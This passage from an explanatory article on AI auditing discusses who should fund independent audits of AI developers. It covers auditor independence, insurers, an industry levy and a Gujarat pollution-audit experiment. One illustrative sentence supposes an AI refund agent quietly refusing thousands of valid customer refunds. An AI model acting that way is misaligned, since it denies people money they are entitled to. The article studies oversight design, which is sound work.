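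Britain has so far relied on voluntary measures. In its roadmap for third-party AI assurance, published in September 2025, the government identified poor access to information as one of the obstacles facing assurance firms. It announced an £11 million innovation fund and proposed a consortium to develop a code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information these firms need. That guidance would make contracts easier to negotiate, but auditors couldn't use it to compel a reluctant company to open its records.

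### Who should pay?

If the agent in the refund audit overpaid by €40 on each of the 130 orders, the shop lost €5,200, which is far too little to justify spending $300,000 on an audit. Auditing the developer makes more sense, because a $1 million audit split among 5,000 shops that use the same model would cost each shop $200.

The developer could pay, as companies do for financial audits. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees raises doubts about the firm's independence. There are so few frontier AI developers that many specialist firms would struggle to stay below that limit. The proposal therefore calls for companies to stop paying their auditors directly by level 3 at the latest.

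Brundage and colleagues consider several other sources of funding, including insurers, a regulator-run fund, large business customers and an industry levy. They find insurers attractive because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. But that incentive applies only to harms they cover, so an insurer would care about a refund agent that caused large claims, but perhaps not about one that quietly refused thousands of valid refunds too small to sue over. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model because there is little evidence about which works best. The Frontier Model Forum also calls for sustainable funding but doesn't propose a specific source.

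Some of the best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that other inspectors might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories reduced emissions.

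The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the central fund achieved alone. A chimney reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether an agent understood its instructions. But an AI audit scheme could copy all of these changes. A public authority would assign the auditor, a common fund would pay a set fee, and a second team would repeat part of the work in the same secure setting. Repeating it would take fairly little work, because the operator's logs would let the second team rerun the original code on the same records.

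A levy could probably raise enough. A charge of 0.05% of revenue would bring in €5 million a year from a developer with €10 billion in annual revenue, about what continuous auditing at level 3 might cost. The law should set the rate for several years at a time, so that developers couldn't threaten to cut the budget after a critical report. Smaller companies could pay less or nothing.

The AI Office can instead reclaim the full cost of its supervision and enforcement from any company it finds has broken the rules. This spares companies that comply, but it would be an unreliable income for a secure setting that has to run all year. It would also be a bad way to pay an operator, because the operator would earn money only when auditors found something wrong.

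The operator needs as much protection from financial pressure as the auditor does. If a developer paid it for each audit, the operator might approve redactions too readily for fear of losing the contract. If it earned a fee for each released passage, it might check passages carelessly. A fixed annual budget from the levy would avoid both problems. Computing would be charged separately, so an auditor who needed another pass through the records wouldn't have to persuade the company to pay for it.
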